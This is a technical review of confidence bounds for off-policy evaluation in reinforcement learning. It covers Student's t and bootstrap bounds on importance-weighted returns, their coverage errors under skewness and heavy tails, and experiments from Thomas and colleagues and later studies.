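The correction has a plus sign for the upper bound. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives an equivalent formula. *Edgeworth Expansion for Student's t Statistic Under Minimal Moment Conditions* (Hall, 1987) shows that such expansions need only the moments that appear in them, so the first correction needs only a finite third moment.

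A long upper tail makes the t lower bound too conservative and the t upper bound not conservative enough. The lower bound is conservative because it uses an estimated variance. With the true σ in the ten-step example, its error rate would be about 6.6%, above the permitted 5%.

The skewness in the example is 17.5, so the correction at 1,000 trajectories is 0.061. That is more than δ itself, and the formula predicts an error rate of −1.1%. The first correction alone is clearly not accurate yet. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, restates the next term, which for Student's t adds the following to the error rate on each side, with κ for the excess kurtosis:

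zφ(z)/n × [ γ²(z⁴ + 2z² − 3)/18 − κ(z² − 3)/12 ]

Here it is 0.030, half the first correction. The table compares the predictions with approximate error rates calculated from the number of trajectories of each kind.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intended error rate | 5% | 5% |
| With the first correction | −1.1% | 11.1% |
| With both corrections | 1.9% | 14.1% |
| Calculated from the example | about 1.5% | about 15% |

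Nearly all of the upper bound's failures occur in the 38% of data sets without a perfect trajectory. These data sets have a low average and a small sample variance, so the upper bound is typically 0.83 and often falls below 0.8. The lower bound fails mostly in data sets with three or more perfect trajectories, but it usually holds even there. Three perfect trajectories raise the average to about 1.02 but the lower bound to only about 0.68.

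The leading errors in coverage at the two ends of a two-sided interval cancel, so a simulation that reports only how often the interval contains the true value can miss a large error on one side.

The first correction falls to a tenth of δ when n is about 490γ². That is about 150,000 trajectories in the ten-step example and over 30 million if it ran for 20 steps, since each step multiplies the requirement by about 1.7. Even for an exponential distribution, whose skewness is only 2, Hesterberg finds that a 95% two-sided interval needs about 5,000 observations before the error rate on each side is within 10% of its target.

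Hesterberg's skewness-adjusted interval, based on earlier work by Johnson, includes the correction in the bound by moving both ends up by γ(1 + 2t²)/(6√n) standard errors. In the ten-step example this raises the lower bound from 0.575 to 0.66. But the analyst must also estimate the skewness from the data, and a third moment depends even more on the largest values than a variance does. The adjustment raises the error rate here from below the nominal level to slightly above it, at about 7%.

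### When the long tail points down

The lower bound is conservative only if the distribution's long tail is on the upper side. If returns can be negative, a large weight can multiply a negative return, and the lower bound then has the same problem as the upper bound above.

Flipping the sign of every return in the ten-step example shows how bad this can be. The evaluation policy's performance becomes −0.8. About 34% of samples of 100 trajectories contain no trajectory with nine or more right moves. These samples typically have an average of −0.46 and a standard deviation of 1.15, which give a t lower bound of about −0.65, well above the true −0.8. The bound is too high in about 85% of these samples, but valid in nearly all samples that do contain such a trajectory. The overall error rate is therefore about 29% instead of 5%, and it is still 15% with 1,000 trajectories.

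In Novak's more extreme version, the variable has mean zero and always takes the same small positive value, except for a rare, large negative one. A sample without the rare value has zero variance, so its t statistic is infinite.

Subtracting a baseline can also turn the tail downwards. To estimate how much better a new policy is than the old one, an analyst might subtract the old policy's performance, 0.5, from each return before weighting it. Suppose the new policy goes right with probability 0.2, so that its performance is 0.2 and the true difference is −0.3. The trajectories with large weights have few moves to the right and returns below 0.5, so their weighted values are large and negative. With 100 trajectories, the t lower bound exceeds the true difference in about 32% of data sets. In a typical sample without the two largest weights, the bound is about −0.21, which implies a performance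 of at least 0.29. The policy would still fail a test against 0.5, but it would wrongly pass one against 0.25.

An analyst may subtract a baseline from the returns before weighting them and add it back after averaging. If the sample contains no large weights, the average of the weighted values is close to zero whatever the baseline, so the final estimate is close to the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, a bad policy whose typical trajectories are missing from the data gets an estimate of about 0.5.

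Rescaling the returns to start at zero avoids this, because the number subtracted is then the lowest possible return, and a policy with no relevant data looks as bad as possible. In the flipped example, adding 1 to each return before weighting produces the same weighted values as in the earlier upper bound on the performance, which have a skewness of 3.8 and a long upper tail. With 100 trajectories, the two corrections predict an error rate of about 2%. Adding the 1 after weighting would shift the bound and the true mean equally, leaving the error rate at 29%.

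Rescaling doesn't guarantee an upward tail. The policy with a success rate of 0.999 already has returns of 0 and 1, and its rare values are the low ones. But the error is small in that case because returns can't fall below zero. A sample of n trajectories has more than a 5% chance of containing no failures only if the probability of failure is below about 3/n. With 1,000 trajectories, a bound of 1 that occurs this often is therefore too high by less than 0.003.

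### The gamma test

Thomas and colleagues tested the t bound on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values, computed 95% lower bounds on the mean, and counted how often each bound was too high in 100,000 trials. The t bound's error rate was well below 5% for the smallest samples and approached 5% as the sample grew. Their truncated bound was never too high, and the bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5%. Thomas repeated the test with a million trials and samples as small as five, and the t bound showed the same pattern.

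These results agree with the skewness formula. For the gamma distribution, which has a skewness of 1.4, the first correction predicts an error rate of 1.5% at 20 draws, 3.9% at 200 and 4.7% at 2,000.

The test provides little information about importance weights, though. The gamma distribution's upper tail falls off exponentially and all its moments are moderate, although Thomas and colleagues describe the tail as heavy and similar to that of weighted returns. The largest 1/1,024 of its values contribute under 2% of the second moment, whereas the perfect trajectory in the ten-step example has the same probability and contributes 61%. The first correction depends on γ/√n, and by that measure 1,000 trajectories of the example correspond to only six or seven gamma draws. The gamma distribution's long tail is also on the upper side, so the test could not have revealed the errors in the flipped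 example.

Thomas and colleagues do warn that caution isn't guaranteed and that the error rate may exceed δ for some distributions.

### Normality against drift

Thomas and colleagues defend the t bound mainly by arguing that drift in the environment may cause a larger error than the normal approximation. We can check this by working out how much performance would have to fall between collecting the data and using the policy to do as much harm as the approximation.

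The defence works well for the original ten-step example. The normal approximation lowers the error rate from 5% to about 1.5%, which does no harm to someone who needs a lower bound. If the evaluation policy's performance fell from 0.80 to 0.75 after the data were gathered, the error rate would be about 4%, and a fall to 0.70 would make it about 10%. Such drift is a greater danger here than the normal approximation, although the t bound's conservatism offsets a little of it.

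The flipped example gives the opposite result. With 100 trajectories and no drift, the error rate is 29%. If the average were normal, performance would have to fall by 0.47, almost half the full range of returns, to cause as many errors. With 1,000 trajectories the equivalent fall is 0.08, which is a plausible amount of drift in some applications. More data reduces the error from assuming normality but not the error from drift, so the defence is strongest for large samples.

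Drift affects exact bounds too, so using the t bound only adds another possible error. In 2015, analysts had to accept that error to get a much tighter bound than truncation could give. Gaffke's bound, which has since been proved, is exact, and in the ten-step example it is also tighter than Student's t.

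## The bootstrap as an approximate lower bound

Student's t treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. The bootstrap instead estimates the shape of that distribution from the data, by drawing new samples from the recorded sample and measuring how much the average varies between them.

### Resampling and the percentile bound

To make one resample, the analyst draws n trajectories at random, with replacement, from the n recorded ones. Some trajectories appear several times, and about 37% don't appear. The analyst usually makes 2,000 resamples and computes the mean importance-weighted return of each. The percentile bound is the δ-quantile of these means, so with 2,000 resamples and δ = 0.05 it is the 100th smallest.

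In the ten-step example, the bootstrap gives a lower bound of 0.60, compared with 0.575 for Student's t. The resampled means are skewed like the data, so their lower tail is shorter than a normal curve's.

A second version reflects the distribution of resampled means around X̄. It assumes that X̄ overshoots the true performance about as much as the resampled means overshoot X̄. If the 95th percentile of the resampled means is U, the lower bound is X̄ − (U − X̄). In the example, U is about 1.05 and the bound is 0.55. This is lower than the percentile bound because the reflected bound subtracts the length of the upper tail, which is longer than the lower tail that the percentile bound uses.

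### The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap

Efron (1987) introduced the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa) in *Better Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*. BCa uses the same resampled means as the percentile bound but picks a different percentile. Efron assumed that some increasing transformation would make the estimate normal, with a constant bias and a standard error that changes steadily with the true value. BCa can be computed without knowing this transformation, because increasing transformations preserve the order of percentiles. One number corrects for the bias and another for the changing standard error.

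Thomas and colleagues use BCa for weighted returns. In the steps below, Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is its 1 − δ quantile, which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05.

1. Draw 2,000 resamples and sort their means, so that ξ₁ ≤ … ≤ ξ₂₀₀₀.
2. Find the share of resampled means below X̄. The bias constant z₀ is Φ⁻¹ of this share, which is zero if exactly half of them lie below.
3. Leave out each trajectory in turn and write yᵢ for the mean of the others. With ȳ for the average of the yᵢ, the acceleration is a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / (6 [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2)).
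4. Compute the adjusted share α = Φ( z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)) ).
5. Let Q = 2001α and let l be its whole part. The bound lies between ξ_l and the next resampled mean:

ξ_l + (ξ_(l+1) − ξ_l) × [Φ⁻¹(Q/2001) − Φ⁻¹(l/2001)] / [Φ⁻¹((l+1)/2001) − Φ⁻¹(l/2001)]

The fifth step is the standard interpolation, which Carpenter and Bithell (2000) describe in *Bootstrap confidence intervals*. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* and the thesis both misprint the formula, starting from X̄ instead of ξ_l and giving a pair of values where their difference should be.

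For an average, the acceleration a is γ/(6√n), where γ is the sample skewness. In the ten-step example, leaving out a perfect trajectory lowers the average by 0.109, while leaving out a typical one raises it by less than 0.001. This asymmetry gives a = 0.09. About 54% of the resampled means lie below X̄, so z₀ is also about 0.09. The adjusted share is then 0.10, so BCa uses roughly the 10th percentile of the resampled means instead of the 5th, and the lower bound rises to 0.64. A fresh set of 2,000 resamples would typically change the bound by about 0.004.

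The table compares the bounds on the idealised sample. The error rates are approximate and come from the number of trajectories of each kind in repeated data sets.

| Bound | Lower bound | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected bootstrap | 0.55 | about 1% |
| Student's t | 0.575 | about 1.5% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.60 | about 2.5% |
| Gaffke | 0.62 | at most 5% |
| BCa | 0.64 | about 5% |

### The lost safety margin

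BCa cancels the leading skewness error, which made Student's t too conservative. If enough moments are finite, the gap between BCa's actual and nominal error rates shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. But BCa also loses the safety margin that the skewness error gave Student's t against other problems. If the evaluation policy's performance in the ten-step example drifts from 0.80 to 0.75, BCa's error rate rises to about 12%, while that of Student's t is about 4%.

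The two accounts of the gamma test differ on whether BCa stays within the permitted level. Thomas and colleagues say its error rate stays around the correct 5% at every sample size. Thomas's thesis, which used a million trials, describes the rate as above 5% but close to it in most of the plot. Even with the 100,000 trials of the first test, chance would move a 5% error rate by only about 0.07 percentage points, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference. The thesis is probably the more careful description.

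Thomas argues that BCa may be reliable enough even for high-risk applications, since medical researchers often use it. That record supports using BCa on medical data, but it is weak evidence that BCa is reliable with importance weights, because in a typical medical study no single patient affects the estimate as much as a perfect trajectory does in the ten-step example.

### Outcomes missing from the sample

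A resample cannot contain an outcome that the sample lacks. If the data from the policy with a success rate of 0.999 contain no failures, every resample has a mean of 1, so the percentile bound is 1, as it was for Student's t. BCa's acceleration is undefined in this case, because its formula divides zero by zero.

As with Student's t, outcomes missing from the data are dangerous mainly when the long tail points down. In the flipped ten-step example with 100 trajectories, data sets without the very negative values are still skewed downwards, so BCa picks a percentile below the 5th. But the bound still cannot fall below the lowest resampled mean, and BCa's error rate is about 25%, hardly better than the 29% of Student's t.

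Infinite variance causes a different problem, which more data does not solve. *Bootstrap of the mean in the infinite variance case* (Athreya, 1987) showed that, for variables with power-law tails, the distribution of the resampled means does not converge to the true distribution of the average. Its limit is random and depends on the sample.

The reason is that a few of the largest values account for much of the variation in the total, however large the sample is. The number of times each of them appears in a resample is roughly Poisson with mean 1. The shape of the distribution of resampled means therefore depends on the sizes of those few values and varies from sample to sample, so the error rate need not approach δ as n grows.

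The bootstrap is partly protected against a few lucky trajectories. Suppose j enormous values of similar size dominate the sample. The probability that a resample contains none of them is about e^(−j), which is 37% for one value, 14% for two and just under 5% for three. At δ = 0.05, these values therefore don't affect the percentile bound until there are at least three of them, which is also when the Student's t bound becomes too high. BCa has the same threshold, because with two such values it uses roughly the 11th percentile, which still falls among the resamples that contain neither.

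With finitely many actions and steps, the variance is finite, so the bootstrap works once the sample is large enough. But at realistic sample sizes, bounded weights can behave like draws from a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance, so the large-sample guarantee may not mean much.

### Resampling the self-normalised estimate

The bootstrap works for any estimate an analyst can recompute on a resample, not only for averages. This is its main practical advantage, because few other bounds can use the self-normalised estimate, which varies much less than the ordinary average. In the ten-step example, BCa gives a lower bound of about 0.77 with the self-normalised estimate, compared with 0.64 with the ordinary average.

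Thomas applies BCa to the self-normalised per-decision estimate. This combination gave the tightest bounds in every experiment in the thesis. When the evaluation policy was at least as good as the behaviour policy, the bounds had an error rate of roughly 5%. Each error rate comes from 100 trials, so chance would often move it by two percentage points.

The results were much worse when the evaluation policy performed worse than the behaviour policy. In one gridworld test, the data came from the near-optimal policy, with a performance of 0.97, and the evaluation policy was the mediocre one, with 0.90. With few trajectories, even the average lower bound was above the evaluation policy's true performance. This happened because the estimate is biased towards the behaviour policy's performance. Resampling measures how much the estimate varies but does not detect this bias.

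In the ten-step example, suppose the evaluation policy goes right with probability 0.2, so that its true performance is 0.2, while the behaviour policy still goes right with probability 0.5. The self-normalised estimate can't fall below the lowest observed return. With 100 trajectories, every trajectory has at least two right moves in 34% of data sets. Every return in these data sets is at least 0.2, and so is every resampled estimate, so the lower bound is too high whichever percentile the analyst chooses. With ten trajectories, this happens in 90% of data sets. With 1,000, it almost never happens, but the BCa error rate is still a little over 20% because in many data sets every trajectory has at least one right move.

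The thesis's pseudocode may add to the problem. It recomputes the self-normalised estimate on every resample but still uses the acceleration formula for the ordinary mean. The usual method calculates the acceleration by recomputing the estimate with each trajectory left out in turn. For the bad policy above, the weighted returns have a long upper tail, while the self-normalised estimate has a long lower one. The ordinary-mean formula would therefore give an acceleration with the wrong sign and raise the bound when it should lower it.

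Thomas replies that these errors are concerning but do little harm when the goal is to improve on the behaviour policy. The bound is still a reasonable lower bound on the performance of the better of the two policies. If the evaluation policy is worse than the behaviour policy, a bound below the behaviour policy's performance will not lead anyone to switch policies. Thomas therefore also counts severe errors, in which the bound exceeds the performance of both policies, and these remained at a reasonable level.

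This defence works only if the baseline is at least as high as the behaviour policy's performance. A hospital might set it lower to allow a slightly less effective treatment that is much cheaper. In the example with 100 trajectories, the data sets without the informative trajectories typically give a bound of about 0.25, so the bad policy would correctly fail a test against 0.5 but wrongly pass one against 0.22. When several behaviour policies gathered the data, the bound may apply only to the best of them, which may not be the one in use. Someone who wants to know how well the new policy will perform, as Thomas's executive does, learns little from a bound on the better of two policies. The defence also rests on experiments, and no theorem limits the rate of severe errors.

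### Bootstraps with learned models

A model of the environment can reduce the variance further. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) combines the percentile bootstrap with two estimates that use such a model.

The model-based version uses each resample to estimate how likely each next state is after each action. It then simulates the evaluation policy in this estimated environment and averages the simulated returns. The 100th smallest of 2,000 such averages is the lower bound. The method needs no importance weights, so it works even without a record of the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

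The other version uses the weighted doubly robust estimate, which starts from the self-normalised per-decision estimate and uses the model's predictions to cancel part of its noise. A wrong model cancels less of the noise, but the estimate still converges to the true performance. To save computation, Hanna and colleagues fitted a single model to all the data for this version instead of fitting a new one to each resample.

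They tested both methods at δ = 0.05 on two tasks. The first was a mountain-car problem of up to 100 steps. Its data came from a policy that chose actions at random, and the evaluation policy reached the goal in about 35 steps. In the second, CliffWorld, a point moves through continuous space around a series of cliffs. They generated 400 data sets at each sample size for mountain car and 100 for CliffWorld. They calculated the true performance from a million simulated runs.

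Both methods' bounds approached the true performance with less data than bootstraps of importance-sampling estimates needed. Their error rates were near or below 5%, although every method could exceed 5% with only two trajectories. In mountain car, the error rates were well below 5% without the bounds being looser. In the model used there, an untried action left the car where it was, a pessimistic assumption that makes a lower bound less likely to be too high. The plots of average bounds exclude every bound that was too high, so they show tightness and must be read with the error rates.

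Hanna and colleagues also tested a wrong model in CliffWorld. The true dynamics were linear, but the model had only constant, squared and cubed terms. The model-based bound quickly converged to a value that was too low. They warn that in another problem a wrong model could just as easily make the bound converge to a value that is too high. More data would then reduce the bootstrap's estimate of uncertainty without correcting the error, because the resampled estimates would all cluster around the wrong value. With the same model, the doubly robust bound was looser than the plain self-normalised per-decision bound until the sample was fairly large.

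Hanna and colleagues also bound the model's bias. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the bias is at most 2√2 × √D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the evaluation policy's true trajectories and the simulated ones. Guaranteeing a bias of at most 0.05 therefore requires D to be below about 0.0003. For non-negative returns the constant could be four times smaller, which raises this limit to 0.005, but that is still hard to achieve over a whole trajectory. They consider the bound too loose to subtract in practice and use it to identify when a model is risky. They suggest checking the model's errors on held-out data, weighted towards what the evaluation policy would do.

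When the model is poor, they recommend bootstrapping the ordinary or per-decision importance-sampling estimate, with returns or rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Without this rescaling, the importance-sampling bootstrap gave overconfident bounds in their preliminary experiments. This fits the flipped example, where negative returns made the long tail extend downwards.

### Coverage in recent studies

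Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2017 methods had no consistency guarantee. They prove one for a different model-based bootstrap in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. They fit one model to the original data and use it to simulate new data sets under the behaviour policy. They re-estimate the evaluation policy's performance on each simulated data set and form a two-sided reflected interval. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the coverage approaches the nominal level as the number of trajectories grows, if the behaviour policy can reach everything the evaluation policy reaches.

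The bootstrap can be very inaccurate with small samples. In a cliff-walking task, where each step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −50, they compared their method with resampling whole trajectories and with resampling single transitions. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true performance, with their average width in brackets.

| Trajectories | Whole trajectories | Single transitions | Model-based |
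|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.93 (944) | 0.99 (2,370) | 0.72 (687) |
| 100 | 0.99 (67) | 1.00 (264) | 0.86 (96) |
| 200 | 0.94 (5.6) | 0.90 (5.5) | 0.88 (5.6) |
| 500 | 0.93 (3.5) | 0.95 (3.5) | 0.95 (3.5) |
| 1,000 | 0.94 (2.5) | 0.95 (2.5) | 0.94 (2.5) |

Wang and colleagues' method misses the true value 28% of the time at 50 trajectories, though they present its shorter intervals as a gain in efficiency. The missing outcomes are again a likely cause. If the data contain an action only once in some state, the model gives the observed result a probability of 1, and every simulated data set repeats it. The figures are also rough, because each comes from 100 data sets with 100 resamples per data set. The 2.5th percentile therefore depends on the two or three most extreme resamples.

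*Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (2026) reports a similar pattern in RiverSwim, a standard test problem with six states in a row. At a sample size of 50, its model-based reflected intervals for a policy's value contained the true value only 35% to 42% of the time, against a nominal 90%. At a sample size of 1,000, they contained it 86% to 88% of the time. Intervals built by resampling whole episodes never contained the true value at a sample size of 50. Episodes were 50 steps long, so if the sample size counts steps, there was only one episode to resample and every resample was identical.

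Heavy tails also slow the convergence of related methods. *Toward Optimal Statistical Inference in Noisy Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each observation a random weight instead of resampling. Its intervals needed more data to reach their nominal coverage when the system's noise followed a t distribution than when it was normal.

Two studies of single decisions bootstrap importance-weighted estimates directly. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests 95% percentile intervals on problems with known answers. For ordinary importance weighting, coverage was close to 95% where the weights were well behaved but fell to 89% in settings that a check of the weights had flagged as fragile. Self-normalised intervals covered the true value more than 95% of the time, but their median width was 20% of the policy's value, compared with 12%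 for a method based on predicted outcomes.

Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, report much lower coverage. Their estimator divides each weight by an average of the weights in similar states, instead of by the average over the whole sample. They bootstrapped both this estimator and the ordinary self-normalised one on classification data sets converted into decision problems. Even with the behaviour policy known exactly, the ordinary estimator's average coverage ranged from 44% to 87% across groups of experiments on the arrhythmia data set, and from 0% to 29% on kropt, the largest data set. The kernel version did about equally badly.

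These figures are weak evidence against the bootstrap, because each experiment measured coverage on only about ten test sets and the design may have introduced a bias. Spear and colleagues flipped 10% of the logged rewards between 0 and 1, but their formulas suggest that they computed the true performance without this noise. If so, the noise shifts every importance-sampling estimate by about 0.1 − 0.2V, where V is the policy's true performance, and more data would not remove the shift. On kropt, the shift would average about 0.03 in absolute value for policies like those they used to gather the data, which is close to the error they report for such policies. A large data set gives a narrow interval around the shifted value, which would explain why coverage was lowest on the largest data set.

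## The bounds compared in experiments

The table lists the lower bounds for the ten-step example, from loosest to tightest. Each uses the idealised sample of 1,000 trajectories at δ = 0.05, with a true performance of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.5. All assume independent trajectories, so the second column lists only further requirements.

| Bound | Further requirements | Needs b? | Exact? | Lower bound |
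|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | None | Yes | Yes | −3.46 |
| Empirical Bernstein | None | Yes | Yes | −0.52 |
| Markov | No negative values | No | Yes | 0.04 |
| Zeroed weights (Bottou and colleagues) | Cut-off taken from the data but treated as fixed | No | No | 0.12 |
| Cantelli | Known second moment of the weights | No | Yes | 0.16 |
| kl inequality | None | Yes | Yes | 0.28 |
| Anderson, one-sided | No negative values, one behaviour policy | No | Yes | 0.30 |
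| Thomas's truncation | No negative values, threshold chosen on separate data | No | Yes | 0.355 |
| Bernstein | Known variance | Yes | Yes | 0.36 |
| Unexpected Bernstein | No negative values, λ fixed in advance | No | Yes | 0.46 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | No negative values, λ fixed in advance | No | Yes | 0.56 |
| Best bet in hindsight | No negative values, fixed sample size | No | Yes | 0.57 |
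| Student's t | Average close to normal | No | No | 0.575 |
| Percentile bootstrap | Resampled means vary as the real average does | No | No | 0.60 |
| Gaffke | No negative values, fixed sample size | No | Yes | 0.62 |
| Bets on returns and weights | Support condition, both bets fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | 0.63 |
| BCa bootstrap | As for the percentile bootstrap, after a correction for skewness | No | No | 0.64 |
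| BCa, self-normalised estimate | As for BCa, with negligible bias | No | No | 0.77 |

The figure for truncation uses the best threshold. Choosing the threshold from part of the data lowers the figure to 0.32 or 0.33 on average. Among the exact bounds, only Gaffke's and those based on betting reach the baseline.

A single small example can't show which bound is best in other problems. The main experiments on whole trajectories use longer tasks, but they date from 2015 and cover only the older bounds in the table.

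### Mountain car

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues applied four exact bounds to the same 100,000 trajectories from the 20-step mountain-car task. The behaviour policy was mediocre, and they created the evaluation policy by adjusting it in a direction that should improve it. The weighted returns had a mean of 0.191 and a maximum of about 316.

| Bound | 95% lower bound |
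|---|---|
| Thomas's truncation | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two figures both correspond to a range b of about 1.5 × 10⁹. The paper gives the range as about 10^9.4, or 2.5 × 10⁹, which would make the two bounds about −216,000 and −9.7 million. The discrepancy doesn't matter in practice, because both bounds are useless with either range.

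Anderson's result shows how much of the mean came from the tail. With 100,000 trajectories, this version of the bound sets the largest 0.43% of the values, about 430 trajectories, to zero. This lowers the mean from 0.191 to 0.055, so those trajectories supplied 71% of it. Truncation keeps much more of their contribution, and at the best threshold, around 100, the range penalty is only about 0.009.

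The paper compares the bounds with the sample mean, 0.191, and doesn't report the evaluation policy's true performance. Because the tail is so long, the sample may well be missing rare trajectories with large importance-weighted returns. If so, the true performance is above 0.191, and all four bounds are looser than the comparison suggests.

### Advertising

In the same paper, Thomas and colleagues also tested the bounds on an advertising simulator they built from the records of a large company's website. The simulator represents each user with 31 numbers, and at each of 20 steps the policy chooses between two groups of advertisements. The return is the number of clicks. The behaviour policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the evaluation policy 0.086, so most trajectories contained no clicks.

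Averaged over ten trials, the truncated bound passed 0.0765 at about 2 million trajectories. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even at 20 million. If −22 was its value at 20 million, the largest possible weight was about 4,000, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5 per step. The two policies were therefore fairly similar, and the difficulty came from the number of steps and the rarity of clicks.

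According to the paper, the website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, but collecting 2 million trajectories would take longer than that traffic suggests because each trajectory follows one user through as many as 20 decisions. Data from running the new policy would also be far more informative. If clicks are roughly independent, about 2,600 trajectories from the new policy would give Student's t an even chance of placing its performance above 0.0765.

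Thomas and colleagues then show how a company might proceed in stages. With 2 million trajectories the lower bound was 0.077, an improvement but hardly worth the cost of switching. Another 3 million raised it to 0.0803. They ran the new policy for a million trajectories and computed the bound from all 6 million. The paper prints the result as 0.81, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.081, since the true value is 0.086.

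Each of these bounds has an error rate of at most 5% on its own, but the chance that at least one of the three is too high could be as large as 15%. A company that plans to keep checking should divide δ among the checks or use a confidence sequence.

### Ten combinations compared

Thomas's thesis tests more methods on more tasks. Seven of its ten combinations apply a bound to per-decision estimates rescaled to be nonnegative. The bounds are Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein, Anderson, Student's t, BCa, truncation and a version of median-of-means. The other three combinations are truncation of ordinary weighted returns, Bottou and colleagues' method of zeroing weights, and BCa with the self-normalised per-decision estimate.

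Thomas built the median-of-means bound by replacing the unknown variance with Maurer and Pontil's upper bound on it. The resulting bound depends on the range and has large constants. With ordinary importance-weighted returns in the ten-step example, its penalty would be about 12, nearly three times Hoeffding's.

The thesis uses three tasks, with 10 to 10,000 trajectories and 100 trials at each sample size. The tasks are the four-by-four gridworld, a new advertising simulator, and a different version of mountain car in which each action lasts 20 of the original time steps. In this version of mountain car, the behaviour policy takes 28 decisions on average to reach the goal and the evaluation policy takes 7.

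In mountain car, the order from tightest to loosest was:

| Place | Combination | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BCa, self-normalised per-decision estimate | No |
| 2 | BCa, per-decision estimate | No |
| 3 | Student's t, per-decision estimate | No |
| 4 | Truncation, per-decision estimate | Yes |
| 5 | Truncation, ordinary weighted returns | Yes |
| 6 | Zeroed weights | No |
| 7 | Anderson, per-decision estimate | Yes |
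| 8 to 10 | Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein, median-of-means | Yes |

A table in the thesis labels the first combination exact, but the text correctly describes it as approximate. That combination also ranked first in the other two tasks, and truncation was the best exact method overall. In mountain car and advertising, truncation did almost as well with ordinary weights as with per-decision ones. The choice of inequality therefore mattered more than the choice of weights, at least among the exact methods.

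In the gridworld, Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and median-of-means never gave a bound above zero. One plot has an axis extending down to −6 × 10⁵⁸. Anderson's bound was sometimes higher than the truncation bound when there were few trajectories, but both were then too loose to be of much use. Thomas suggests computing both at δ/2 and taking the higher one, which is valid by the union bound and loosens each bound only slightly.

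The exact bounds had error rates near zero in every test. This agrees with the theory, but 100 trials are too few to measure how conservative a bound is. A bound with a true error rate of 3% would produce no errors in about one in 20 such experiments. Student's t and BCa had error rates of around 5%, apart from the failures of the self-normalised estimate described in the previous section.

The new advertising simulator used data from a different company. It had 10 features instead of 31 and 10 steps instead of 20. The behaviour policy's click rate was 0.00432 and the evaluation policy's was 0.00496. Thomas took 90,000 trajectories from the behaviour policy and 10,000 from a policy that chose between the two groups of advertisements at random. The truncated bound was 0.00447, which is above the behaviour policy's click rate, so 100,000 trajectories were enough to certify an improvement.

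This is a twentieth of the 2 million in the earlier paper. Part of the reduction must come from the shorter trajectories, but the weighting method, the company and the size of the improvement also changed, so the two tests don't show how much each change contributed.

According to the thesis, researchers at Adobe were evaluating new policies in 2015 with plots of the confidence in every possible lower bound, and were working to pass the method on to a product team. The thesis warns that the confidence levels in such a plot apply to each bound separately, not to all of them at once. If someone looks at the whole curve and then quotes its most persuasive point, the stated confidence no longer applies.

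### Data needed to improve a policy

In those tests the evaluation policy was fixed. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues let an algorithm search for a candidate policy and then applied the safety test to it, using the initial policy's performance as the baseline and δ = 0.05. The search favoured candidates with high estimated performance, provided their predicted lower bound reached the baseline.

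In mountain car, the truncated bound never allowed a policy change with 50 trajectories, but it did with 900. Student's t and BCa needed less data. With 200 trajectories, both had raised the average return to about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5,000, all three methods found an optimal policy.

With a restricted search, the truncated bound needed 400 trajectories instead of 900. The restricted search considers only mixtures of the initial policy and another policy. In a half-and-half mixture, for example, an action that had probability 0.4 under the initial policy can only have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Thomas and colleagues introduced the restriction to prevent overfitting and chose the proportions by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the search. The restriction also limits the importance weights. In this example, the action's one-step ratio can't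 exceed 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, compared with 2.5 for an unrestricted policy.

These numbers are far smaller than the millions of trajectories in the first advertising test. The trajectories here contain fewer decisions, and the initial policy left a lot of room for improvement. A search can also pick a policy whose improvement is easy to certify, which isn't possible when the evaluation policy is fixed.

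The thesis repeats these experiments with per-decision estimates for truncation and self-normalised estimates for BCa. In a simplified gridworld, only BCa with the restricted search ever changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but every combination improved it with 700. For advertising, Thomas writes that BCa needed as few as 1,000 trajectories, but the smallest sample in the corresponding plot is 10,000.

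For comparison, Thomas and colleagues considered conservative policy iteration, an earlier method that also guarantees improvement with high probability. In the gridworld, it would have needed more trajectories than their plots cover to change the policy even once. The thesis calls this comparison unfair, because the method's inventors intended its guarantee as a theoretical result.

### Repeated tests and the erratum

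An algorithm can also improve a policy in steps, by running each approved policy to gather data for the next search. Better policies produce data that are more informative about even better ones. Thomas and colleagues tested this method with batches of 100 trajectories in the gridworld and 50 in mountain car. With 200 mountain-car trajectories in total, it reached average returns between 0.7 and 0.86 using Student's t or BCa, compared with 0.6 from a single search.

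The algorithm never approved a policy worse than the initial one in the gridworld or in advertising. In mountain car it did so in fewer than 0.6% of cases, whichever bound it used. This is much lower than BCa's error rate of around 5% for a fixed evaluation policy, probably because the search rarely proposed a policy worse than the baseline. The low rate therefore suggests that the procedure as a whole is safe, but it is only weak evidence that the bounds themselves are reliable.

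For repeated tests, the paper gives 2δ as the upper limit on the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds. This is a misprint, which Thomas (2017) corrects to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. The thesis also gives kδ. The mountain-car plot covers 900 trajectories in batches of 50, which allows 18 tests, so the limit at δ = 0.05 is 90% instead of 10%.

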